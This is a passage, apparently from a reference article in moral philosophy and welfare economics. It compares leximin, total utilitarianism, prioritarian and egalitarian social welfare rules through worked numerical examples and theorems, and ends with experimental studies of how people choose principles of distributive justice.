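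If only levels are comparable, the size of a loss can't matter. Raising Ann from 2 to 3 by lowering Bob from 90 to 4 must be ranked the same way as raising her from 2 to 3 by lowering him from 5 to 4, because relabelling 90 as 5 keeps everyone in the same order. So every such conflict must have the same answer. They can't all be ties, because then raising Ann to 2.5 and raising her to 3, with the same loss to Bob, would be equally good, which Pareto forbids. The rule must therefore always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one, and separability makes the answer independent of who else exists. Minimal equity rules out always favoring the better-off person.

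This is a weak case for leximin, because it relies on a premise that requires us to ignore something we usually know. A leximin supporter who relies on the second result must say that nobody can tell whether a broken leg is a bigger loss than a pinprick. The utilitarian argument from the first result has a similar problem, since it requires that nobody can tell whether a torture victim is worse off than a contented millionaire. One might still prefer leximin because it needs less information, but d'Aspremont and Gevers think this advantage is illusory once we allow any comparisons between people. They considered it more natural to allow both kinds of comparison, and asked which rules would then remain.

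Deschamps and Gevers (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, considered rules for at least three people that satisfy independence, Pareto, anonymity and separability. They also required the ranking to stay the same if we add a constant to everyone's level or multiply all levels by a positive number. They showed that any such rule is leximin, leximax or one that ranks by total welfare whenever totals differ. The last group includes total utilitarianism and rules that use leximin to break ties between equal totals. Adding minimal equity rules out leximax, which leaves only leximin, with its absolute priority for the worst off, and the rules that rank by total welfare first.

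Separability excludes rules that weight people by their rank, since a bystander's level can change the ranks of the people affected. The condition on scales excludes prioritarian rules such as adding up the square roots of welfare levels. By that rule, (2, 4) is better than (0, 9), with a total of about 3.4 against 3. Adding 100 to every level reverses the ranking, since (100, 109) then totals about 20.4 and (102, 104) about 20.3. If the zero of welfare is a convention, adding 100 to every level only changes the scale and should not affect the ranking.

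But anyone who compares populations of different sizes already needs a zero that is more than a convention. If the neutral level is real, we have no reason to require that the ranking stay the same when we move it, and we can use the square-root rule again. So the theorem is mainly a problem for people who want a middle way without fixing a zero.

It also does not favor leximin over the sum. Adding continuity leaves only total utilitarianism, and Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, proved a result of this type without restricting which comparisons are possible. Supporters of leximin can reply that absolute priority inevitably produces jumps near a tie, so continuity assumes what it is supposed to prove. That seems right, but total utilitarians can make the same complaint about Hammond Equity.

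### Limited sacrifices

Many people who reject Hammond Equity would accept a milder principle. In *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, Zuber (2018) starts from two principles that limit how much the better off must give up. He states both for generations, but they apply to any group of people.

- *Limited sacrifice for the rich future* concerns one poor person and any number of richer people who are all equally well off. For any gain to the poor person, there is some smaller loss such that imposing it on each of the others is acceptable, however many of them there are.
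- *Limited sacrifice for the long future* concerns one rich person and many poorer people who are all equally well off. There is some fixed loss and some fixed number such that the rich person may bear that loss whenever at least that number of poor people gain, even if each gains very little.

In both cases, the people who start out better off must not end up below the others.

Zuber adds two conditions. The first combines anonymity with a weak form of Pareto. The second, *Consistency*, says that when a population is divided into two groups, an option that is at least as good as another for each group considered alone is at least as good for the whole population, and an option that is better for each group is better for the whole. Given these conditions, either sacrifice principle implies that if two populations of the same size differ in their lowest level, the one with the higher lowest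 level is better.

Suppose a gain of 1 for one poor person justifies a loss of 0.01 for each richer person. Take 8,700 copies of the pair (2, 90), so that 8,700 people are at level 2 and 8,700 are at level 90. Raising one poor person from 2 to 3 and lowering every rich person by 0.01 is acceptable for the people involved, by assumption, and by Consistency the other poor people, who are unaffected, don't change that. After this is done for each poor person, the rich have lost 87 each and everyone is at level 3. So 8,700 copies of (3, 3) are at least as good as 8,700 copies of (2, 90). By Consistency, (3, 3) must also be at least as good as (2, 90), because if (2, 90) were better, 8,700 copies of it would be better too. A gain of 1 for one person therefore justifies a loss of 87 for another.

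The second principle divides gains instead of copying sacrifices. If a rich person may lose 1 whenever a thousand poor people gain anything at all, we can divide a gain of 1 for each of them into 87 parts and take 1 from the rich person for each part. Repeating this for other rich people, and copying populations as before, leads to the same priority for the worst off.

The argument depends mostly on Consistency. The cap limits each sacrifice separately, but Consistency lets the sacrifices add up in a large population and then applies the result to a small one. Someone could accept the cap and reject this last step. For example, one rule counts the worst-off person's level in full, the next person's at a half, the next at a quarter and so on. Everyone above the worst off then has a combined weight of less than 1, so the rule satisfies the first sacrifice principle. It ranks (2, 90) above (3,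 3), by 47 to 4.5, but with 8,700 copies of each the ranking reverses, because the 90s come so far up the list that they hardly count. It is unattractive for a rule's ranking of two options to depend on how many copies of them there are, but that may be easier to accept than taking 87 from one person to give 1 to another.

Total utilitarians can accept Consistency and reject the sacrifice principles. They would object in the first round, because taking 0.01 from each of 8,700 people is a total loss of 87 for a gain of 1. Zuber's theorem therefore has little force against them. It is a problem for people who want to protect the worst off from being outweighed by large numbers of small benefits to others, but don't want to give the worst off absolute priority.

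The theorem does not determine the ranking when the lowest levels tie. Zuber adds continuity, which gives maximin. Adding separability instead gives leximin. If the worst-off person is at the same level in both options, separability lets us raise that level by any amount in both without changing the ranking. If we raise it enough, the second-worst-off person in each option becomes the worst off, and the theorem applies again.

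### Who has the strongest complaint

The main philosophical defence of absolute priority starts from the idea that we must be able to justify a policy to each person separately. In Thomas Nagel's version, from the 1970s, we compare options by how unacceptable each is to the person with the strongest complaint against it, and choose the one that is least unacceptable by this measure. Suppose we choose (2, 90, 90) over (3, 5, 5). Ann can object that she is at 2 when nobody had to be below 3. Bob and Cat would have lost a great deal under the other option, but each would still have been better off than Ann. If the strength of a complaint depends only on how badly off a person ends up, Ann's is the strongest, however many people are in Bob's position.

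The last "if" is doubtful, because how much a person stands to lose also seems to matter. Harsanyi gave an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a little time. Suppose the cancer patient's life as a whole is at level 21 with the drug and 20 without it, and the other patient's is at 70 with it and 25 without. Leximin gives the drug to the cancer patient. But the otherwise healthy patient seems to have the stronger complaint, since they would lose most of a good life so that someone else could gain a few weeks. Reaching this judgment only requires comparing two people's claims, not adding claims together, so one can reject leximin and still refuse, as Taurek and Scanlon do, to combine different people's claims.

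However, it is difficult to turn this reply into a ranking. Suppose the better of two options is the one that leaves the smaller maximum loss, and consider three options for Ann, Bob and Cat:

- A: (0, 1, 2)
- B: (1, 2, 0)
- C: (2, 0, 1)

Cat loses 2 if B is chosen over A, while nobody loses more than 1 if A is chosen over B, so A is better than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A. This ranking is circular, even though by anonymity all three options are equally good. Giving extra weight to losses among the badly off doesn't break the circle, because a fall from 2 to 0 includes the falls from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0, so it is larger than either on any scale.

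Leximin avoids the circle by ignoring the size of losses, and total utilitarianism avoids it by letting Ann's and Bob's smaller losses together balance Cat's larger one. Someone who sides with Harsanyi's healthier patient but refuses to add complaints together must either avoid the circle some other way or give up the idea that "better than" is transitive.

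## The case for egalitarian rules

Total utilitarianism and leximin often favor equality, but neither counts inequality itself as a loss. Suppose Ann's welfare is 2 whatever we do, and Bob's can be either 3 or 1,000. Both rules rank the second outcome higher, and neither counts the larger gap against it. An egalitarian regrets that gap even if she agrees that the second outcome is better overall.

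The philosopher Larry Temkin defends this view in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The examples here assume that nobody deserves to be better off than anyone else.

Inequality also has bad effects, such as envy and the power of some people over others. But those effects already lower people's welfare, so a total utilitarian counts them too. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, excludes them with his Divided World, in which two halves of humanity live on either side of an Atlantic that nobody has crossed. In one state, one half has a welfare level of 100 and the other 200. In the second state, everyone is at 140. The second state has a lower average, and since neither half knows the other exists, the inequality in the first does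 no harm. Someone who still prefers the second state because the first is unequal is a *telic* egalitarian, who thinks that inequality in itself makes an outcome worse.

*Deontic* egalitarians object to unequal treatment rather than unequal outcomes. If a gust of wind scatters some goods unequally just before we share them out, they may see nothing to correct. Unlike the telic view, theirs does not rank populations. The telic view in its most natural form covers everyone who ever lives, which implies that it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. Many people would find that hard to believe. Parfit suspects that those who care only about inequality within a single community are really concerned about injustice.

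### Equality and priority

Prioritarians can prefer 140 for everyone without caring about the gap, because they count gains for more at lower levels. Parfit explains their view by an analogy with altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian's concern for Ann depends on how low her level is and would be just as strong if Bob did not exist.

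Prioritarians give a population the value

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. Square roots are a convenient choice for levels above neutrality, though they do not give enough priority to the worse off to favor 140 for everyone in the Divided World. For that, g has to flatten out faster.

Each term in this sum depends on one person's level, so no term can reflect a gap between two people. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, therefore distinguishes the two views by additive separability, which the prioritarian formula has and the egalitarian formula lacks. Fleurbaey (2015), in a paper also called *Equality versus Priority*, replies that we should separate the reasons for a ranking from the ranking itself. An egalitarian and a prioritarian may rank outcomes identically and disagree only about why.

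### The equally distributed equivalent

Economists measure how much worse inequality makes a population by comparing its average welfare with its *equally distributed equivalent*. This is the welfare level everyone would have in an equally good population of the same size with no inequality. If someone thinks (1, 9) is exactly as good as (4, 4), its equally distributed equivalent is 4. Its average is 5, so they judge the inequality to be as bad as a loss of 1 unit per person.

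Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, start from the result that any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity, Pareto and continuity depends only on the equally distributed equivalent and population size. Leximin is not continuous and has no such equivalent, because it ranks (1, 9) above (1, 1) but below every equal pair higher than (1, 1).

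Egalitarians can combine the two numbers in different ways. *Average egalitarianism* ranks populations by the equally distributed equivalent alone, which is 4 for (1, 9). *Total egalitarianism* multiplies it by the number of people, which gives 8. When everyone has the same level, these rules agree with average and total utilitarianism, respectively.

The square-root rule also makes (1, 9) as good as (4, 4), since √1 + √9 = √4 + √4. A total egalitarian could take every equally distributed equivalent from that rule, and would then rank all populations of the same size exactly as the prioritarian does, as Fleurbaey's point suggests. They would disagree once the number of people changed:

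| | One person at 25 | Two people at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 5 | 6 |
| Total egalitarianism | 25 | 18 |

Neither population contains any inequality, so the total egalitarian ranks them by total welfare. The prioritarian discounts the single person's high welfare and so ranks the pair higher.

Broome argues that prioritarians and egalitarians also rank gambles differently. Suppose one coin toss puts Ann and Bob both at 9 or both at 1, and another puts one of them at 9 and the other at 1. The expected sum of square roots is 4 in both cases, so a prioritarian who ranks gambles by that sum is indifferent. An egalitarian prefers the first toss because it never produces a gap between them.

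### Weighting people by rank

The prioritarian formula values each level separately. A rule can instead rank people from worst off to best off and give smaller weights to those who are better off. The weights behind the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic for income inequality, are consecutive odd numbers, such as 3 and 1 for two people or 5, 3 and 1 for three. Dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights gives the equally distributed equivalent. For (1, 9) this is (3 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 4 = 3, which equals the average level of 5 times one minus the Gini coefficient of 0.4. John Weymark's generalized Gini rules, from 1981, allow other weights as long as no one gets a larger weight than someone worse off.

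These rules can compare populations of the same size without a neutral level. Their ranking stays the same if we add 100 to everybody's level, whereas a ranking by square roots can change. But the importance of Ann's gain depends on how many people are below her, so the levels of people unaffected by a choice can change which option is better.

Parfit compared a population with everyone at 150 to one with half its members at 200 and half at N, and asked how high N must be for the two to be equally good. He found the question hard for values of N between about 120 and 150, and he thought that people who value both equality and total welfare have no principled way to answer it. With one person in each half, the rules give the following answers.

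| Rule | N at which (N, 200) is as good as (150, 150) |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | about 107 |
| Weights of 2 and 1 | 125 |
| Gini weights of 3 and 1 | about 133 |
| Leximin | None: (N, 200) is worse below 150 and better from 150 up |

A formula makes a person's answers consistent, but it does not remove Parfit's difficulty, because someone still has to choose the weights, such as 2 and 1 or 3 and 1.

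### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

In *Justifying social discounting* (2012), Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed weights that shrink by a constant factor from each rank to the next. They applied the rule to generations. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, extended it to populations of any size, which they give the value

β(u(w₍₁₎) − u(c)) + β²(u(w₍₂₎) − u(c)) + … + βⁿ(u(w₍ₙ₎) − u(c))

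where w₍ᵣ₎ is the level of the person at rank r, counting from the worst off, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The function u transforms welfare and can be a straight line. The constant c is a critical level at or above neutrality, though it works as one only when nobody is above it. An extra person at c pushes everyone above c up a rank, which lowers their weights.

If β is ½, c is 0 and welfare is untransformed, (1, 9) has a value of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.75. Apart from a factor of two, this is the rule in the reply to Zuber's theorem about limited sacrifices. The weights sum to less than 1, so a population in which everyone is at level 5 has a value below 5, however large it is.

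Asheim and Zuber prove that a ranking satisfies the following seven axioms exactly when it has this form.

1. *Order.* The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. *Continuity.* Among populations of the same size, the ranking has none of leximin's jumps near a tie.
3. *Suppes–Sen.* Sort two populations of the same size from worst off to best off. If one is at least as high at every rank and higher at some rank, it is better. This combines anonymity with Pareto.
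4. *Existence independence of the best off.* Adding a person at the same level to two populations of equal size does not change their ranking, provided that nobody in either is better off than the newcomer.
5. *Existence independence of the worst off.* The same holds if nobody in either population is worse off than the newcomer, and here the two populations may differ in size.
6. *Existence of a critical level.* There is some level, at or above neutrality, and some population size such that adding a person at that level makes no difference when nobody is above it.
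7. *Existence of egalitarian equivalence.* If one population is better than another, there is a welfare level such that arbitrarily large populations with everyone at that level rank between the two.

The fourth and fifth axioms produce the constant factor. Adding a person at the bottom of each population moves everyone else up one rank. If this never changes the comparison between populations, the weights at ranks 2 and 3 must have the same ratio as those at ranks 1 and 2, and likewise for each later pair of successive ranks. Gini weights violate the fourth axiom. With weights of 3 and 1, (2, 4) beats (1, 6) by 10 to 9. If a third person at 10 joins both populations, the weights become 5, 3 and 1, and (1, 6, 10) beats (2, 4, 10) by 33 to 32.

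Total utilitarianism satisfies the first six axioms but not the seventh. The totals for (9, 9) and (5, 5) are 18 and 10. If everyone is at the same positive level, the total exceeds 18 once the population is large enough, and if that level is zero or below, the total never reaches 10. So no level keeps the totals of arbitrarily large populations between 10 and 18. With β at ½, the values of (9, 9) and (5, 5) are 6.75 and 3.75, and large populations at level 5 have values between these, just under 5.

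Total utilitarians will object to that seventh axiom because it limits how much value any number of extra people at a given level of wellbeing can add. Anyone who thinks the billionth good life adds as much value as the first has little reason to accept it. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, show that the axiom, together with some uncontroversial conditions, rules out the repugnant conclusion even without the other new axioms.

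### Between the sum and leximin

Asheim and Zuber also show that as β approaches 1, the weights become nearly equal and the rule approaches critical-level utilitarianism applied to transformed welfare. If u is a straight line and c is zero, this is total utilitarianism. They show that as β approaches 0, each person's weight far exceeds the combined weight of everyone above them, and the rule approaches *truncated leximin*. This rule compares the smaller population with the same number of the worst off in the larger one, and uses the critical level to break ties. If the critical level is 6, (3, 5, 7) is better than (3, 5), because the two worst off tie and the third person is above 6. If the third person were at 5.5, the larger population would be worse.

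With untransformed welfare and c at zero, rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks (2, 90) above (3, 3) if β is above 1/87 and reverses the ranking if β is below 1/87. A small enough β gives leximin's answer for any such pair, but no single β does so for all of them. At β = 0.01, for example, the rule ranks (3, 3) above (2, 90), as leximin does, but unlike leximin it ranks (2, 1,000) above (3, 3).

So the rule fills the space between total utilitarianism and leximin, which is what many people who reject both are looking for. But it is an odd sort of compromise, because it can approve a change that both of them condemn. Spears and Budolfson describe a case of the following kind. Suppose that β is ½ and everybody keeps their rank:

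- The second-worst-off person gains 1.
- The worst-off person and the eighteen people at ranks 3 to 20 lose 0.001 each.
- A million people above them lose 1,000 each.

The gain adds 0.25. The small losses subtract less than 0.001. The million large losses also subtract less than 0.001, because the weights beyond the twentieth add up to less than a millionth. The change is worse under leximin because the worst-off person loses, and worse under total utilitarianism because the losses are a billion times the gain.

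A higher β makes this less extreme, but in a large population β has to be extremely close to 1 before most people count more than negligibly. With β at 0.999999 and eight billion people, the worst-off ten million carry more than 99.99% of the weight. Asheim and Zuber note that if we keep β fixed and copy two populations enough times, the rule ranks the copies as truncated leximin ranks the originals. A real compromise would therefore require choosing β for a particular population size, and it is hard to see why the moral importance of the tenth-worst-off person should depend on that choice.

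### The levelling-down objection

The best-known objection applies to telic egalitarianism in general. Suppose half a population is blind, and we blind the other half. The inequality disappears, but nobody is better off. If inequality is bad in itself, the change must be an improvement in one respect. Many people find this absurd, even though no sensible egalitarian thinks the change would be an improvement overall.

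Egalitarians need not prefer the levelled-down outcome, though the objection is sometimes put as if they must. Parfit calls those who sometimes prefer it *strong* egalitarians. *Moderate* egalitarians never do, because they hold that when inequality increases without harming anyone, the gains to those who benefit always outweigh the added inequality. Gini weights illustrate this. If Bob rises from 4 to 8 while Ann stays at 4, the average rises from 4 to 6. The deduction for inequality is 1, so the equally distributed equivalent rises from 4 to 5. However far Bob rises, the deduction grows half as fast as the average. In general, a rule that gives everyone a positive weight obeys Pareto, because raising anyone's level raises the weighted sum.

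Such a rule can still give inequality a lot of weight. Parfit's moderates rank (100, 200) above (100, 100) but may rank (70, 200) below (100, 100), although one person gains 100 and the other loses only 30. Rank-discounting with β at ¼ gives this ranking, with equally distributed equivalents of 120, 100 and 96. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, protect Pareto differently. They first discard any option that another option beats, even after people trade places, and consider equality only among the rest. Given (4, 4), (5, 9) and (3, 14), they discard (4, 4) because (5, 9) is better for both people, then choose (5, 9) over (3, 14) because it is more equal.

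Obeying Pareto answers the charge that egalitarians would blind people. It doesn't answer the charge that they see something good in the result. Temkin accepts that charge: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He traces the objection's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody in any respect. He offers two counterexamples:

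- A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have children later. The later children would be different people. If the earlier children have lives worth living, using up the resources is worse for nobody, yet most people think it is the worse policy.
- In one afterlife, the worst sinners fare better than the saints, and in another, both fare as they deserve. The first may be worse for nobody, but it seems worse in at least one respect.

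The first example shows only that the Slogan fails when a choice affects who exists. The second covers people who exist either way, but it assumes that desert matters. Parfit also thinks comparing saints with sinners comes too close to the question of whether inequality is bad. He concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

Ingmar Persson has argued that prioritarians are in a similar position. If we can raise either Ann from 10 to 15 or Bob from 50 to 55, they think raising Ann produces the better outcome, even though Bob would gain just as much. So they also think the value of a change depends on more than how much it benefits people. This weakens the usual reason for preferring priority to equality, but prioritarians can still deny that a change that helps no one is good in any way.

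An egalitarian who also wants to deny that levelling down is better in one respect can make the value of equality conditional. On this view, which Temkin mentions but does not adopt, equality improves some outcomes but contributes nothing when everyone is blind. Fleurbaey's distinction between rankings and reasons suggests another reply. A Gini rule ranks (4, 4) below (4, 8), and that ranking does not imply that (4, 4) is better in one respect. The claim comes from describing the rule as an average minus a penalty for inequality, and an egalitarian need not make it if she describes the same rule as giving more weight to people at lower ranks. The drawback is that she can then no longer say that inequality is bad in itself, which was the reason for adopting the rule.

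Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, attacks both views without mentioning levelling down. He assumes that "better than" is transitive and adds two premises. The first is that one world is better than another if it is better for every individual who exists in either. The second is that one world is better than another if it has higher average and total wellbeing and no more inequality. The first premise makes (10.1, 0.1) better than a world with one person at 10, if we grant that existing at 0.1 is better for the second person than never existing. The second makes one person at 10 better than (4.9, 4.9). It follows that (10.1, 0.1) is better than (4.9, 4.9), although it is extremely unequal and its total is only slightly higher. A total egalitarian who uses Gini weights rejects the first step, since she values (10.1, 0.1) at 5.2 and the single person at 10. A prioritarian who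 adds square roots accepts the first step but rejects the second, for the same reason that he ranked two people at 9 above one at 25.

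## Small gains for many people against the claims of the worst off

When every option has the same number of people, total utilitarianism, leximin and egalitarian rules can each favor a different one. Suppose the welfare levels of Ann, Bob and Cat, in that order, can be P = (1, 16, 100), Q = (9, 36, 49) or R = (10, 10, 10).

| | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 117 | 94 | 30 | P |
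| Equally distributed equivalent, from square roots | 25 | 28.4 | 10 | Q |
| Equally distributed equivalent, from Gini weights | 17 | 22.4 | 10 | Q |
| Lowest level | 1 | 9 | 10 | R |

Each square-root figure is the square of the average root. The roots for P are 1, 4 and 10, which average 5, so its figure is 25. The roots for Q are 3, 6 and 7, which average 5⅓, so its figure is 28.4. With Gini weights of 5, 3 and 1, P comes to (5 × 1 + 3 × 16 + 100) / 9 = 17 and Q to (5 × 9 + 3 × 36 + 49) / 9 = 22.4. Leximin ranks R first because R's lowest level is the highest of the three. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with untransformed welfare ranks P first if β is above about 0.64, R first if β is below about 0.04, and Q first in between.

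Many people would choose Q. Moving from Q to P takes 8 of Ann's 9 units and 20 of Bob's to give Cat another 51. Moving from Q to R takes 26 from Bob and 39 from Cat to give Ann 1. But the rules that pick Q face an objection in larger populations, because they still let enough tiny gains outweigh the loss of nearly everything the worst-off person has. Suppose Ann is at 9, everyone else is at 100, and lowering Ann to 1 would raise each of the others to 100.01. Under total utilitarianism, this change is an improvement if there are more than 800 other people. With Gini weights it takes about 1,600, and with square roots about 4,000.

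Under leximin, that change is never an improvement. However, lowering all of those people from 100 to 10 would be an improvement if it raised Ann from 9 to 9.001.

### Two tyrannies

Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, ask whether a rule can avoid both results. They call sacrificing Ann for tiny gains to many people the tyranny of aggregation, and sacrificing many people for a tiny gain to Ann the tyranny of non-aggregation. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, give a version of the theorem in which four conditions conflict:

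- *Minimal aggregation.* If one person loses and everyone else gains, the change is an improvement, provided that the loss is small enough and the gains are large enough.
- *Minimal non-aggregation.* For any gain to one of the worst off, there is some loss small enough that imposing it on all of the best off is worth it, however many of them there are.
- *Replication invariance.* Copying everyone in both options the same number of times does not change which option is better.
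- *Acyclicity.* The ranking never goes in a circle.

They illustrate the first two with numbers. Suppose a gain of at least 2 for someone below level 10 justifies a loss of 1 each for any number of people above level 80. Suppose also that, in a group of five, a gain of at least 50 for each of four people justifies a loss of less than 5 for the fifth.

1. By minimal aggregation, (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100).
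2. Copy both a hundred times. By replication invariance, 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200 is better than 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100.
3. Now start with 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. Raise one poor person to 3 and take 1 from each rich person. By minimal non-aggregation, this is an improvement.
4. Do the same for each of the other 99 poor people. The result is 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100, reached entirely through improvements, which contradicts step 2.

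The proof works for any numbers. As in Zuber's argument about limited sacrifices, each rich person loses little at each step but 100 in total.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if the conditions are weakened in two ways. The worst off could have this protection only if they are desperately poor and the best off are very rich, and large gains could be required to outweigh a small loss only in populations above a certain size. They also prove a parallel result about which acts are permissible. If all 101 distributions from the start of step 3 to the end of step 4 are available, none is permissible, because minimal non-aggregation forbids every one except the last, and minimal aggregation together with replication invariance forbids the last.

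Each familiar rule violates at least one of the four conditions. Total utilitarianism, prioritarian rules and Gini weights violate minimal non-aggregation, and leximin violates minimal aggregation. Comparing options by the strongest individual complaint leads to cyclic rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, though it satisfies the other three conditions. The remaining possibility is to reject replication invariance.

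### Counting gainers by number or by share

Weights that halve with each step up the ranks, as in rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = ½, satisfy every condition except replication invariance. Copying two populations enough times can reverse their ranking, as with (2, 90) and (3, 3) earlier. Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest, as a possible rationale, that inequality may be more alarming in a large population because more people are at a disadvantage. But they find replication invariance compelling and doubt that giving it up is a promising solution.

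*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2023) examines how much aggregation a rule can allow if it gives up replication invariance. Sakamoto distinguishes two principles. Under *quantitative aggregation*, one person's small loss is worth it whenever at least a fixed number of others, say five, each gain a large enough amount. *Ratio aggregation* requires the gainers to make up a fixed share of the population, such as 90%.

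Quantitative aggregation conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even without replication invariance. The proof needs only transitivity and weak Pareto. Suppose 51 people are at level 5 and 765 are at 200. Suppose also that a gain of 2 for a poor person justifies a loss of 1 for every rich person, and that a loss of 1 for anyone is acceptable if five others gain 50 each. Raising all the poor people, one at a time, puts them at 7 and the rich at 149. Then take 1 from a poor person three times, each time giving 50 to a new group of five rich people. That poor person is now at 4, and fifteen rich people are at 199. Repeating this for each poor person, with different rich people every time, leaves all the poor at 4 and all the rich at 199. Since every step was acceptable, transitivity makes the final outcome acceptable too, which violates weak Pareto because everyone is worse off than at the start.

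Requiring a large share of the population to gain blocks this argument, because five people out of 816 are too few. If 90% of the population had to gain each time, most of the rich would gain 50 in every round and would end up far above 200. Sakamoto proves that ratio aggregation and minimal non-aggregation are compatible for suitable sizes of gains and losses, by constructing a rule that satisfies both. It gives a population the value

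λ × (sum of wᵢ − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare)

where θ is a poverty line and λ, a number between 0 and 1, can depend on population size. If λ is 0.2, raising one person by 1 below the line is worth about as much as raising everyone's average by 0.25. So a poor person's gain of 1 justifies a loss of 0.2 for each of any number of people above the line. But their loss of 1 is worth it if 90% of a large population gains 0.3 each.

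Rank-discounted utilitarianism doesn't satisfy ratio aggregation, because it gives almost no weight to most members of a large population. Sakamoto gives an example with β at about 0.99 and welfare transformed by square roots. Everyone in a population of a million starts at 100. If the worst-off person falls to 90 while the other 999,999 people rise to 300, the outcome is worse under this rule.

His own rule has problems too. As he points out, with λ at 0.2 and the line at 0, lowering one person from 0 to −100 counts as an improvement if it lets everyone else in a huge population rise from 100 to 200. A more serious problem may be that the rule protects each poor person separately. If a million people are below the line, raising each of them by 1 justifies a loss of about 250,000 for everybody else, provided nobody falls below the line. Any transitive rule that satisfies minimal non-aggregation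 will add up sacrifices in a similar way, so it can limit what the rich owe to one poor person but not what they owe to many.

Keeping replication invariance narrows the choice of rules further. Sakamoto shows that leximin is the only rule for populations of equal size that satisfies it together with anonymity, Pareto and *strong non-aggregation*. Strong non-aggregation has no thresholds for poverty or affluence. It says that for any gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that we may impose on any number of others, as long as they stay better off than the person who gains. Together with the other axioms, it gives the worse off the same absolute priority as Hammond Equity does, although it seems much milder.

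The choice between Q = (9, 36, 49) and R = (10, 10, 10) shows how. Suppose a gain of 0.5 for one person justifies a loss of 0.01 for any number of better-off people. In 3,940 copies of Q, we can then raise each person at 9 to 9.5, one per round. Every round takes 0.01 from everyone who started at 49, and 2,640 of the rounds also take 0.01 from everyone who started at 36. The result is 3,940 copies of (9.5, 9.6, 9.6), which is better than the copies of Q but, by Pareto, worse than the same number of copies of R. By replication invariance, R is therefore better than Q. Few would give up anonymity or Pareto, so anyone who prefers Q must reject strong non-aggregation or replication invariance.

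The person who gains need not be the worst off in the whole population, so the argument yields leximin's tie-breaks as well as maximin.

### Absolute priority below a line

Fleurbaey and colleagues also describe a solution that keeps replication invariance and limits aggregation instead. Large gains to many people would outweigh one person's small loss only if the gainers stay below some line, such as the level needed for a decent life. One such rule first minimizes the total shortfall below the line, measured in square roots or some other prioritarian way, and breaks ties by the prioritarian total for everyone. It weighs gains and losses below the line against each other, but no gain above the line can outweigh a loss below it.

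The choice between Q and R then depends on where the line is. If it is at 9, neither Q nor R leaves anyone below it, and Q wins the tie-break with a total of 16 against about 9.5. If it is at 10, Ann falls short in Q, so the rule picks R and takes 65 units from Bob and Cat to give her 1. In a larger population, it would lower everyone else to the line for a tiny gain to one person just below it, so the tyranny of non-aggregation remains, but only in favor of people below the line.

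Another proposal determines which options we may choose without ranking them all. It measures each person's complaint against the best they could get from any available option, and chooses the option whose largest complaint is smallest. Comparing everyone with their own best available result avoids the circles that come from comparing options two at a time. But adding an option that we would not choose can change which of the others we choose. Suppose Ann and Bob can have (2, 6) or (5, 4), and we measure complaints in plain welfare. The largest complaint is Ann's 3 under (2, 6) and Bob's 2 under (5, 4), so we choose (5, 4). Now add (0, 9). Bob could have had 9, so his complaint against (5, 4) rises to 5, and we choose (2, 6), whose largest complaint is still 3. Two of the proposal's three authors think that a permissible option must remain permissible when other options are removed, and the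 third thinks this requirement is too strong.

### What people choose

Rawls and Harsanyi both made claims about what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested those claims with groups of five students, who could choose among four principles or propose their own:

- maximize the lowest income
- maximize the average income
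- maximize the average income, subject to a minimum that the group sets
- maximize the average income, subject to a limit on the gap between richest and poorest

The students first had to pass a test on the principles. In the standard version, they then practised on four problems by choosing a principle and drawing an income class from a bag. They earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. In a sample problem, maximizing the lowest income meant choosing a distribution from $15,000 to $21,000 over one from $12,000 to $32,000.

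The groups then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If a group agreed unanimously, the experimenters used a distribution that fit the chosen principle and assigned each student to an income class at random. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Other versions changed the stakes, gave students a $40 credit they could lose, removed all mention of justice, or had students earn their income by correcting spelling mistakes.

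Of the 81 groups in Canada, the United States and Poland that chose a principle, 63 (78%) chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten chose to maximize the average without restriction, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income. One participant wanted everybody to have the necessities and cared little about how incomes were distributed beyond that. All the groups that could talk without a time limit reached agreement. The seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the researchers had them vote after five minutes.

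The groups agreed less about how high to set the minimum. The average was about $10,300 to $11,300 at the three North American universities, slightly above the $10,000 that the study treated as the poverty level. In Warsaw it was $19,700.

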